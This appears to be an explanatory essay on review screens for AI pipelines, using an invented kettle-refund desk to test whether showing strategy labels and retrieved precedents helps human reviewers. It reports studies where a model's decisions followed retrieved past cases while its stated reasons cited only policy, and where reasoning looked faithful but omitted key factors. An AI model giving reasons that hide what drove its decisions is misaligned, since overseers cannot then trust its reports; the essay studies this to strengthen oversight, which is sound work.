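# Showing Reviewers the Strategy an AI Chose and the Examples It Retrieved

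## What an intermediate label is and the case for showing it

Many AI products are pipelines, which produce their output in several steps and pass the result of each step to the next. Often a human reviewer can approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect. Designers have to decide whether to show the reviewer only the finished output, or also show the choices the model made along the way and let the reviewer change them.

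In an invented example, a customer writes to the refund desk of an online kitchenware shop. She says her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the full €40 back, but attaches no photograph. A language model reads the complaint and chooses from a fixed list of three strategies: ask for evidence, offer a partial refund, or decline and explain. It chooses to offer a partial refund. The pipeline then searches the desk's files for similar complaints and gives the model the three closest, which concern a chipped teapot, a dented toaster and a leaking kettle, each with the decision a clerk recorded. The model uses the strategy and these past cases to draft a reply offering the customer €12. A reviewer has about a minute to decide whether to send it.

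An intermediate label is a short, readable record of a choice made before the final output. "Offer a partial refund" is a strategy label, which names the approach the model chose from a fixed list. The teapot, the toaster and the leaking kettle are retrieved examples, which are past cases, documents or passages that the pipeline fetches from a store and gives to the model. A past case together with its recorded decision is a precedent, so the refund desk's three examples are all precedents. If the reviewer thinks nobody should get money without a photograph, she can replace "offer a partial refund" with "ask for evidence", and the pipeline searches and drafts again from there. Replacing a label this way is an override, whereas changing €12 to €15 in the draft is ordinary editing, because it leaves the earlier choices as they were.

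Real pipelines have much the same structure. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service system in which a model receives entries retrieved from a help database and then picks one of three actions: answer, ask for clarification, or hand over to a human. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a UK utilities company's pilot of a complaint desk where separate AI agents extract the details from an email, gather the background and draft a reply, with human checkpoints. Producing a strategy label takes little engineering. A prompt in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) lists the strategies with their definitions, tells the model to choose one, and asks for two fields in order, "strategy" and then "text". Because a language model writes from beginning to end, the strategy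 is already in its context when it starts on the text and can influence what it writes, but the text won't necessarily follow the strategy.

### What a label is not

A confidence score is a single number for how likely the output is to be right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes displays of this kind from displays of the assessments behind the advice. A reviewer who sees "82 percent" beside the kettle reply may worry about the 18 percent chance that it is wrong, but the score contains nothing she could replace.

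An explanation written after the output is easier to mistake for a label. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide refund and warranty requests and give a one-sentence reason each time. One guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. When shown three past cases marked DENY, the model approved the request in none of six tries. After the researchers changed only those marks to APPROVE, it approved the request in all six. The paper prints the reason for one of those approvals, which cites the policy's clause on amenities that do not function and does not mention past cases. A reviewer who saw only that reason would have checked the policy. Showing her the three past cases as well would at least have put the cause in front of her.

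People may also use evidence and explanations differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who drew on the evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, and those who drew on its explanations tended to report relying more. These are correlations, so participants' existing attitudes toward relying on the AI may have influenced which they used.

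A reasoning trace is free text that a model writes on the way to its answer. The trace may contain the choice of strategy, but the reviewer has to find it, and she cannot correct the strategy by picking another item from a list. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by scoring a discrete label against a known answer and leaving unrestricted reasoning text aside. A fixed list also lets the desk count, for example, how often the model declines and how often reviewers overrule it.

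An engineer's log may contain exactly the same words as a label, but different people read it, and at a different time. A log read a week later can help engineers improve the next release, but it is too late to stop the original reply. In the system of Wu and colleagues, engineers replay the record of each step to find out whether the search, the ranking or the final selection went wrong. The customer's chat window shows the answer and some related questions, but not the internal item numbers, rule evidence or retrieval scores.

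Machine learning has a formal model of a choice that people can read and edit, called the concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a model to predict human-readable concepts first, such as bone spurs on a knee x-ray, and then to compute its answer, the severity of the arthritis, from those concepts alone. The answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the input *x* into concepts and *f* turns the concepts into an answer. The refund desk has no such bottleneck because its drafting step reads the complaint as well as the label. Koh and colleagues call this kind of path around the concepts a side channel.

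### Five premises

The case for showing labels is that they split one hard judgment into smaller ones. With only the draft, a reviewer has to use the complaint and her memory of the policy to work out whether €12 is a sensible offer. With the label and the past cases, she can ask whether a partial refund is the right kind of answer and whether those cases are really like this one. Mishra and colleagues report that practitioners who work with diagnostic systems combining several kinds of data have asked for similar component-level evidence, so that they can apply their own expertise to each source. A reviewer who traces a mistake to an early step in the pipeline can also correct it there instead of rewriting the reply by hand.

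Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. People can judge whether a label is right.
2. The label and examples shown influenced the output.
3. Reviewers use them to check the output, not as a reason to approve it.
4. A correction makes the output better.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, compared with showing the output alone.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent should give the argument about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). The premises are not really independent, and each can be partly true, but the calculation is a reason not to accept the argument just because every step sounds plausible.

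If premise 1 is false, one experienced reviewer would ask the kettle customer for a photograph, another would pay her, and neither could say why the other was wrong. An override would then only replace one opinion with another. A reviewer must be able to recognise a partial refund when she sees one and to tell whether this complaint calls for it. Even recognising a strategy can be hard. In *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists who labelled therapists' turns agreed well on some of ten strategies and poorly on others. Judging whether a strategy is called for can also be hard. Yao and colleagues gave three annotators 40 requests and the written policy, and for 35 of the requests the policy did not directly decide the answer. The researchers had picked these requests because they were close calls, so the share would be lower in an ordinary queue, but close calls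 are the cases where a desk most wants a reviewer.

Premise 2 concerns influence, which is how much the output changes when someone changes a label or example and holds everything else fixed. Influence is easy to confuse with adherence, which is the share of outputs that carry out the declared strategy, according to judges who cannot see the label. If the model would have offered the kettle customer €12 under any of the three labels, adherence to "offer a partial refund" is perfect, but the label has no influence. It describes the reply without having affected it. Koh and colleagues point out that when a model predicts concepts and the answer side by side from the same input, editing a concept cannot change the answer.

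A designer also can't assume that recorded decisions influence every model in the same way. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points, while the largest Claude and GPT models in the test showed no detectable pull towards the recorded decision. Chen and colleagues had two older open-weight models decide whether to use a stored memory about a user, ignore it, update it or ask. Supplying the right label for the situation raised accuracy by 7.3 points in one model and 11.9 in the other. This shows that the models respond to a label from outside, but not that a label a model writes for itself reflects how it reached its decision.

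If premise 3 fails, the label makes people more likely to accept the output without helping them judge it. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right three times out of four. Some participants saw only the overall advice, and others also saw one assessment based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. The extra assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent and lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. People became more accepting even though the two assessments had no influence, in the sense of premise 2, on the overall advice, since all three came from independent calls to the same model.

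Accepting more of an AI's suggestions can improve decisions when the AI is usually right. Decisions in that experiment improved by an average of 2.2 points, a smaller gain than the study had the power to confirm. But the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, and no group of participants exceeded 66.9 percent. If a label only makes people approve more often, a refund desk could get more of the same benefit by sending the replies without a reviewer. A rise in trust or approval without a matching rise in correct decisions is reassurance. Experimenters can test for it by showing a sham label, which is random or shuffled, to measure the effect of having any label at all.

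Premise 4 can fail even when reviewers check carefully, because overriding the AI doesn't always correct an error. Across all the groups that Mishra and colleagues studied, participants overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, for a total of 30.5 percent. The AI was right three times in four, so random overrides would have rejected right advice three times as often as wrong advice. The actual ratio was about two to one, so participants had some ability to spot errors, but most of their overrides still did harm. At the refund desk, an override also starts a new search and a new draft, either of which can go wrong. When the prompt supplied the right label, the models that Chen and colleagues tested chose the matching action only 52.7 and 65.0 percent of the time, though they had to work out which action each label called for. Correcting concepts did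 raise accuracy for Koh and colleagues, in models whose answers depend only on the concepts.

If reading a label and three past cases adds eight seconds to each of 200 replies a day, the reviewer needs about 27 more minutes. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how many more wrong refunds she catches. Premise 5 should be tested against a reviewer who reads only the reply, because she already learns a good deal from it. Anyone who reads "we can offer you €12" knows that the strategy was a partial refund, so the label may add very little on short replies like this one. The reviewer usually can't infer the past cases from the draft, so showing them gives her more new information, which may help or mislead her.

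### Counting reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "overreliance" to mean accepting AI output that is wrong and "underreliance" to mean rejecting AI output that is right. Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank client, who may distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

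Counting approvals of right and wrong replies has a weakness. When a reviewer approves a right reply, she may have been persuaded by it, or she may have held the same view from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, and compute two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

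$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

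Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the refund desk tries this on 100 complaints for which a senior panel has already decided the right strategy. The reviewers first choose a strategy themselves. Then they see either the pipeline's reply alone or the reply with the label and past cases, and choose again. All the numbers are invented.

| Reviewer's first choice | Pipeline's choice | Complaints | Right in the end, reply alone | Right in the end, label and cases shown |
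|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| wrong | right | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| right | wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **80** | **83** |

When reviewers see only the reply, RAIR is 15/24 (0.625) and RSR is 9/12 (0.75). When they also see the label and cases, RAIR rises to 21/24 (0.875) and RSR falls to 6/12 (0.5). Underreliance drops from nine complaints to three. Overreliance rises from 11 to 14 if it includes every wrong reply that a reviewer accepted. Schemmer and colleagues count only people who had the right answer and gave it up, and by that count overreliance doubles from three to six.

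The bottom row shows three more right decisions with the labels, so they helped on these 100 complaints, but the gain depends on the sizes of two groups. RAIR went up by a quarter and RSR went down by a quarter, so the net gain is a quarter of 24 minus a quarter of 12. If the pipeline got worse or the reviewers got better until those two groups traded sizes, the same behaviour would leave the desk with three fewer right decisions per hundred. Approvals rose from 82 to 91, three times the increase in right decisions, and an approval rate is the figure a desk is likely to have.

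The same opposition can appear in real counts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians used an assistant that showed its sources. They switched to the assistant's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had first been wrong (RAIR 64.3 percent), and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong (RSR 64.6 percent). Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but RSR was far lower when a physician thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

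Unlike medical exam questions, refund replies have no answer key, and two replies to the kettle customer may both be acceptable. Raees and Papangelis warn that researchers developed most reliance measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks. Before a desk can compute RAIR and RSR, it has to decide which strategies count as right for each complaint, and it can do that only if the people it asks can agree.

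## Strategy labels: can people agree on them, and does the output follow them?

Recognising which strategy a finished reply uses is easier than judging which one a complaint calls for, so a list of strategies should first be tested on whether people can use it to label finished replies, and it should pass before they use it to judge complaints.

### Ten moves and five psychologists

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have labelled what therapists do, so their field gives a fair idea of how well a list of labels can work. Baldo and colleagues built a list of ten "moves", each naming something a therapist's turn does in a conversation. Five psychologists tested the list. None had helped design it, and all had more than six years of independent practice. After training on two transcripts, they separately labelled 2,620 therapist turns from 55 conversations. Nineteen of the conversations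 were human therapy, and in the other 36 the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the therapist opposite a simulated client.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement they observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if someone dealt the same labels out at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random. Alpha corrects for chance because people often agree by luck when a few labels are common. Suppose two refund clerks label 100 complaints, and each uses "offer a partial refund" for 50, "ask for evidence" for 30 and "decline and explain" for 20. Random labels in those proportions would differ on 62 complaints. If the clerks disagree on 20, they agree 80 percent of the time, but alpha is 1 − 20/62, or about 0.68.

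A therapist's turn could carry several labels, so the researchers also counted partial agreement. If one psychologist marks a turn as inquiry and another marks it as both inquiry and shared understanding, they agree on one label out of two, and the turn counts as half a disagreement.

On the human transcripts, the ten possible pairs of psychologists had a mean alpha of 0.627. They disagreed a little over a third as much as random labels would. The pairs ranged only from 0.593 to 0.658, so no single psychologist dragged the average down. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, although Baldo and colleagues note that their figure is in line with other studies of therapists' skills. For someone designing a review screen, the average matters less than the spread between moves:

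| Move | What the therapist's turn does | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or detail | 0.710 |
| Shared understanding | Reflects or validates what the client said | 0.652 |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill in the session | 0.592 |
| Action planning | Sets a concrete next step | 0.590 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works | 0.584 |
| Goal setting | Picks what to work towards | 0.578 |
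| Interpretation | Suggests a meaning the client had not voiced | 0.454 |
| Challenge | Questions a belief or a contradiction | 0.335 |
| Process alignment | Checks or repairs how the therapy is going | 0.329 |
| Supporting change | Strengthens hope or readiness to change | 0.185 |

Rare labels tend to have a lower alpha, and the study counted process alignment only nine times. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because psychoeducation was rarer than either challenge or supporting change, and the psychologists agreed on it far more often. Some strategies are probably easier to agree on because the wording makes them clear, as when a therapist explains how panic works. In the manual's example of supporting change, "You've already taken some meaningful steps", a reader has to guess whether the therapist wants to motivate the client or just to acknowledge her effort.

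The same is likely to hold for a refund desk. "Decline and explain" is easy to recognize in a reply, but a label such as "rebuild trust" would probably do about as badly as "supporting change". Three clerks and a hundred old replies would be enough to roughly check each common label before it goes on the screen.

### What an override shows when experts disagree

When experts disagree about a label, an override is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that for a group of borderline complaints, 60 percent of experienced clerks would ask for evidence and 40 percent would offer a partial refund. If reviewers override whenever they would have chosen differently, a pipeline that always picks the majority's strategy will have 40 percent of its labels overridden. Two clerks chosen at random would disagree on 48 percent of these complaints (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so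 the pipeline agrees with the clerks more often than they agree with each other, despite its high override rate.

The desk can measure this baseline by sending some labels chosen by experienced clerks through the same review, without telling the reviewers who chose them. If reviewers override the clerks' labels about as often as the model's, the model is probably no worse than the clerks at choosing labels.

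Emotional-support conversations show how misleading a single expert's choice can be as an answer key. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, GPT-5 matched the human supporter's exact sequence of strategies in only 0.67 percent of replies. In *HEART* (2026), which used conversations from the same collection, ESConv, people judged which of two replies was more supportive. GPT-5 ranked first of 18 entries, and the replies from the original conversations ranked last. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the comparison is loose, but a model can depart from what the human did and still write a reply that people prefer.

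*HEART* also found that people and models picked the same reply in 78.7 percent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (79.5 percent). On ambiguous comparisons, agreement between people and models fell to 61.3 percent. Some of that drop follows from the definition of "ambiguous", which required both a lack of consensus among the human judges and mixed rankings from the models. The comparisons were also between whole replies, not strategy labels. Still, if many of the ambiguous cases have no single right answer, we would expect people and models to disagree more where people disagree with one another.

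### Writing a list that people can apply

The first rule in Baldo and colleagues' manual is to label a turn by what it does, whatever its grammar. "What evidence supports that idea?" is a question, but it tests a belief, so it counts as a challenge and not just as inquiry. At the refund desk, "Would €12 settle this for you?" is a partial refund because it offers money, but a clerk who goes by the wording might label it "ask for evidence" because it is a question.

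Definitions written one at a time tend to overlap, so the manual also contrasts twelve pairs of moves that people confuse. For example, shared understanding stays within what the client has said, while interpretation adds the therapist's own link or meaning. The desk would need a similar distinction between "ask for evidence" and "decline and explain", since the reply that refuses a refund "unless you can send a photograph" seems to fit both. It could label the reply "ask for evidence" if a photograph could still change the outcome.

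Contrasting a label with similar ones doesn't always produce good agreement. The manual separates challenge from both inquiry and interpretation, but alpha for challenge was still 0.335. Tying the definition to specific content in the text may help more. Under the manual, a question about the client's reasons for change can count as supporting change. The researchers narrowed this definition in their instructions for an automatic classifier, requiring the turn to credit change, effort or skill the client had already shown. A question alone never qualified. The classifier's agreement with the psychologists on this label was 0.326, compared with 0.185 among the psychologists themselves. The higher figure is still poor, and other differences between the classifier and a human reader may explain part of the gain.

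A list that allows only one label per reply will misdescribe many replies. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found more than one strategy in 2,525 of 13,767 supporter responses in ESConv, or 18 percent, and seven strategies in one response. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies* counts turns in the same collection somewhat differently and reports 17.7 percent. In one of its examples, a supporter describes her own struggles, reassures the other person and asks a question in one message.

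The kettle reply could also do two things, offering €12 now and asking for a photograph before paying any more. If the screen shows only "offer a partial refund", the reviewer may miss the request. Allowing several labels fixes this but makes the list harder to use. With a list of only eight strategies, Bai and colleagues found 193 distinct sequences in ESConv, even after merging repeats. For a refund desk, a main label and an optional second one would probably cover nearly every reply.

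Another option is to merge labels. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) cut a list of 16 strategies to eight in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, mainly to save computation. Merging two labels that people confuse will also raise agreement, but it removes a choice from the reviewer. If clerks can't reliably separate "offer a voucher" from "offer a partial refund" and the customer gets €12 of value either way, the desk loses little by merging them. It shouldn't merge "ask for evidence" with "decline and explain" just because clerks mix them up, since the customer cares about the difference.

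The list also needs a "none of these" option. Baldo and colleagues include one for greetings, scheduling and other turns that make no therapeutic move, and it can't be combined with another label. Their classifier assigned it to 4.2 percent of the human clinicians' turns. Without this option, people force odd cases into the nearest label and agree less on that label. A refund desk would need it for thank-you notes, legal threats and questions about a different order. If the share of cases labeled "none of these" starts to grow, the list is probably missing a strategy the desk needs.

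### Reading the reply without seeing the label

Even if the desk's clerks can apply its list of labels, the desk still has to find out whether the labels are related to the replies.

If a pipeline asks a model to name the strategy of a text it has just written, the label may be accurate, but it can't have influenced the text. Bai and colleagues showed why the order matters by training an older chatbot, BlenderBot, in several ways. One version wrote the name of a strategy and then the text for it, and it matched the human supporter's strategies exactly in 19.1 percent of responses. Another predicted strategy and text side by side and matched in only 2.2 percent. Yet of the eight systems compared, the side-by-side version came closest to the human replies on BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording. Shared wording is a crude measure of quality, but this result suggests that a text can look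 right even when its label is wrong.

To measure adherence, the desk draws 200 recent replies, hides the declared labels and shuffles the order. Two clerks get each complaint and reply, together with the list and its definitions. Each of them classifies every reply alone, and a third clerk settles the disagreements. Only then does anyone look up the declared labels. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

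| Declared label | Judged a partial refund | Judged a request for evidence | Judged a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a partial refund | 114 | 3 | 3 | 120 |
| Ask for evidence | 4 | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Decline and explain | 12 | 0 | 18 | 30 |

The judges' reading matches the declared label in 177 of 200 replies, so adherence is 88.5 percent. If the labels were shuffled among the replies, about 47 percent would match by chance. Adherence is lower in the bottom row, where only 18 of 30 replies decline. The other 12 include an explanation of why no refund is due, followed by an offer of €5 as a gesture of goodwill. A reviewer who trusts the label and skims these replies will approve the payments without realizing it.

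The two clerks' agreement should be reported next to the adherence figure, because if they often differ about what a reply does, the list of labels may be the cause of low adherence. The clerks also have to work without seeing the label, since people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already filled in. In *CoPlay* (2026), a study of AI companions for video games, four raters checked 420 replies. They couldn't see the names of the models, but they could see labels that an AI judge had already assigned. As the paper acknowledges, this therefore measured agreement with reviewed labels and not independent ground truth.

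A model can do much of the classifying. Baldo and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times on each turn and took the majority label. Its mean agreement with the psychologists on the human transcripts was 0.644, slightly above their agreement with each other. The classifier was very consistent from run to run, but that doesn't show it was right about supporting change, because the psychologists hardly agreed on that strategy themselves.

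### Forcing a different label

High adherence is no proof of influence, which needs a test of its own:

1. Pick 100 complaints for which the pipeline chose "offer a partial refund" and a sensible clerk might have asked for evidence.
2. Keep the complaint, the instructions, the model and the three past cases as they were. (An ordinary override would fetch new cases, and these can sway the reply too.)
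3. Draft five replies to each complaint with the original label and five with "ask for evidence" in its place.
4. Mix up all the replies and have blind judges classify them.

The desk needs several drafts for each label because a language model can write different replies to exactly the same input. The influence of switching from label *a* to label *b* is then

$$I(a \to b) = P(\text{reply does } b \mid \text{label } b) - P(\text{reply does } b \mid \text{label } a)$$

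Two hypothetical pipelines both have 94 percent adherence to "offer a partial refund", and 2 percent of each pipeline's replies under that label ask for evidence. When the desk forces "ask for evidence", 81 percent of the first pipeline's replies ask for it, so the influence is 79 percentage points. Only 9 percent of the second pipeline's replies do, an influence of 7 points. The two look identical on the review screen until a reviewer overrides the label. With the second pipeline, a reviewer who wanted a photograph of the kettle will usually get another offer of €12 instead.

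The judges should be able to give a reply two labels here as well. A model told to ask for evidence may follow the new label by requesting the photograph but keep its old decision to pay the €12.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets out a formal version of this test for models that write a checklist, a rubric or a query before they decide. It keeps the input fixed, edits the intermediate structure and checks whether the decision changes to match. In its tasks, each edit implies a definite new answer, so the researchers can score the result without human judges. In a refund letter, the amount can be scored this way, although most of the text has no definite answer. Under "decline and explain", the payment should be €0, and a short script can check that in every forced reply.

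The forced-label test shows whether the drafting step follows the label, which a reviewer needs to know before relying on overrides. It doesn't show why the model chose its original label. The past cases may have led the model to €12 first, and it may then have chosen the strategy that fits.

### What random strategies did to maths tutoring

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, ran something close to a forced-label test. Experienced teachers reviewed 700 real exchanges in which an online tutor responded to a primary-school pupil's maths mistake. For each, they recorded three decisions: what kind of error the pupil had made, which strategy to use (for example, give a hint or simplify the question) and what the strategy was for. The researchers then had models answer the pupil with no decisions, the teachers' decisions, the model's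 own decisions or randomly chosen ones.

Other teachers compared these answers with the original tutor's, without knowing who or what had written them. They used a scale from −2 to 2, where anything above zero means that they preferred the new answer. The overall scores were:

| | No decisions | Teachers' decisions | Model's own decisions | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
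| Llama-2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Answers written by the expert teachers scored 1.02. With random decisions, GPT-4 scored about two thirds lower than with the teachers' decisions, and lower than with no decisions at all. The paper's abstract gives the first drop as 97 percent, which doesn't follow from these scores. The decisions clearly influenced what GPT-4 wrote.

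In one exchange, for example, a pupil thought that 15 − 6 was 11. With no decisions, GPT-4 congratulated the pupil as if 11 were correct. With random decisions, it just gave the answer, 9. With the teachers' decisions, it split 15 into 10 and 5 and worked through the subtraction.

The study is limited as evidence about strategy labels because Wang and colleagues changed the error, the strategy and the intention together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the strategy. Their judges rated the quality of the answers but didn't check whether each answer carried out its declared strategy. The study also didn't measure what pupils learned. The results for the other two models differed from GPT-4's. Llama-2 scored slightly lower with the teachers' decisions than with none, although Wang and colleagues report a significant improvement for all three models. GPT-3.5 did worse with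 its own decisions than with none, which they attribute to it correcting the mistake outright in almost every case. All three models are old now, and current ones may follow such decisions more closely.

On average, GPT-4 did as well with its own decisions as with the expert teachers', even though the choice of decision mattered a good deal.

Zhao and colleagues also generated replies to the same conversation under different strategies. When people compared 100 pairs, they preferred the strategy of the higher-scoring reply in 61 percent of cases and that of the lower-scoring reply in 15 percent. But a scoring model was used to select pairs in which one reply scored high and the other low, and strategy was part of the score, so the comparison can't show how often a new strategy would change an ordinary reply.

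### Moves as tools

How a pipeline presents the list to the model can matter as much as what is on it. Baldo and colleagues gave three models partial therapy transcripts and had them write the therapist's next turn. In one condition, each move on the list was a tool, a function the model can call. The model had to call at least one before replying, and the call returned brief advice on how to carry out that move. In another condition, the same descriptions of the moves appeared in the prompt instead, and in a third there was no list.

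The researchers compared how often each model made each move with how often the clinicians did. The average gap was 7.83 percentage points with no list, 7.28 with the list in the prompt, and 4.18 with the tools. The tools helped some models much more than others. GPT 5.6 Terra's gap fell from 9.26 to 2.18 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.49 to 7.53. On the human transcripts, the models asked for information in 64.4 percent of their turns without the tools and 44.1 percent with them, compared with 27.4 percent for the clinicians.

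The prompt's weak effect fits with Bai and colleagues' observation that including definitions of the strategies in their own prompt sometimes made the models perform worse. They left the definitions out for that reason. Human judges need those definitions, but a model may make little use of them until it has to commit to a choice.

The commitment alone may not explain the difference, because the tools also returned drafting advice that the prompt condition lacked. Separating the two effects would require a version in which the model calls a tool and gets nothing back, or one in which it gets the advice without choosing a strategy.

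The experiment also doesn't show how often the models' turns followed the moves they declared. The models declared a move through a tool call, and a classifier then labelled the finished turn from the conversation alone, without seeing the call. Comparing the two labels turn by turn would have measured adherence, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It reports how often each move occurred overall and how often the models' moves matched the clinician's. The models made four attempts at each turn. With the tools, at least one attempt matched a move that most of the psychologists had seen in the clinician's real turn in 63 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent without the tools.

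Overall frequencies don't show whether each reply follows its label. If 50 replies labelled "offer a partial refund" ask for evidence, and 50 labelled "ask for evidence" offer a partial refund, the desk's totals will match even though every label is wrong. The psychologists' agreement on Claude's simulated sessions was 0.599 with the tools and 0.522 without, which is an indirect hint that the tools made the replies easier to read. But these were different sessions with a different mix of moves, so the tools may not be the reason.

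### Stated reasons

Some review screens add a sentence under the label explaining why the model chose that strategy. Neither the adherence test nor the forced-label test checks whether this explanation is accurate.

Researchers have two common ways to check whether stated reasons match what drove an answer. They can plant a hint in the question, such as the user's own opinion, and see whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. Or they can edit the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a series of such tests and concludes that faithfulness, the match between the reasoning and the real causes, depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning rather than being fixed for each model. One of the studies it covers found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more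 faithful than models that don't reason at length, but it used only one kind of hint, on multiple-choice exam questions. Another found that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor, which makes the model hard to monitor.

This is a reason for the refund desk to show the label without the sentence explaining it, at least until someone has tested the explanations. "Offer a partial refund" only describes the reply, so the reviewer can check it by reading the reply. If the screen adds "because the damage is minor", she would need experiments to know whether the damage had anything to do with the choice. The desk could easily run the hint test by adding to some complaints that the customer has spent €2,000 in the shop this year, then checking whether the offers go up while the stated reasons still mention only the damage.

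### What gets past the label

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues designed so that the answer depends only on readable concepts, ought to be safe from this sort of problem. In practice, information often gets past the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines concept leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\ 0)$$

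Here $\text{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy with its own estimates of the concepts, and $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the best accuracy possible from the true findings on a knee x-ray is 85 percent and the model reaches 90, the extra five points came from information outside the concepts.

Information often leaks through the exact value of a score. A model usually passes on a score, such as 0.73 for "bone spurs", rather than a plain yes or no. That score can also contain information about other features of the image, which the last step of the model learns to use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes scores that carry extra information about other concepts from scores that carry extra information about the answer. It also counts side channels as a source of leakage.

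*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests. The first shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance (10 percent with ten classes). The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should never reduce accuracy if the model uses what the concepts mean. The paper's own model passed both tests. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its last step used information about the answer contained in the continuous concept scores.

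*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests how leakage affects human corrections, using generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot. A known rule links a robot's type to body parts such as the shape of its feet. Correcting a standard bottleneck model's concepts to their true values raised its accuracy by an average of 7.4 percentage points when it had been trained on accurate concept labels, but lowered it by 14.7 points when another model had supplied the labels. The researchers then re-entered the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed no concept, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The loss therefore came from erasing the extra information in the scores, and it would have happened whatever the person entered.

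Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a pipeline in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into an action is also a concept bottleneck. At the refund desk, the direct path from the complaint to the draft is deliberate, because a three-word label is too little to write a decent reply from. Other paths around the label may be accidental. If the model writes a few sentences of reasoning before it picks "offer a partial refund", those sentences may remain in its context while it drafts. Replacing only the label would then leave the new label next to an argument for the old one. Deleting the reasoning too may remove a detail that the draft needed, such as that the customer had already received one faulty kettle.

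The desk can run nearly the same re-entry test on a batch of complaints. Someone re-enters each complaint's existing label as an override, and the pipeline drafts a new reply from the same past cases. If the new replies differ from the originals more than two ordinary drafts for the same complaint differ from each other, overriding has changed something besides the label.

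## Retrieved examples: did what is shown move the model?

Next to the strategy label, the refund desk's screen shows three past cases: the chipped teapot, the dented toaster and the leaking kettle. A reviewer will probably assume that the model offered €12 because clerks had made similar offers in those cases. The model did receive the cases, but that alone doesn't show that they changed its reply.

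### Passages, precedents and samples

Designers use the word "example" for at least three things. One is a cited passage, which is a piece of text, such as a clause of the refund policy, that the reply cites to support a statement. A reviewer can read the clause to check whether it supports the statement, but not whether the model got the statement from it.

The reviewer can check a precedent's facts and its recorded decision. If the toaster case is like this one and the clerk decided it correctly, she has a reason to treat the kettle customer the same way, whether or not the toaster case influenced the model.

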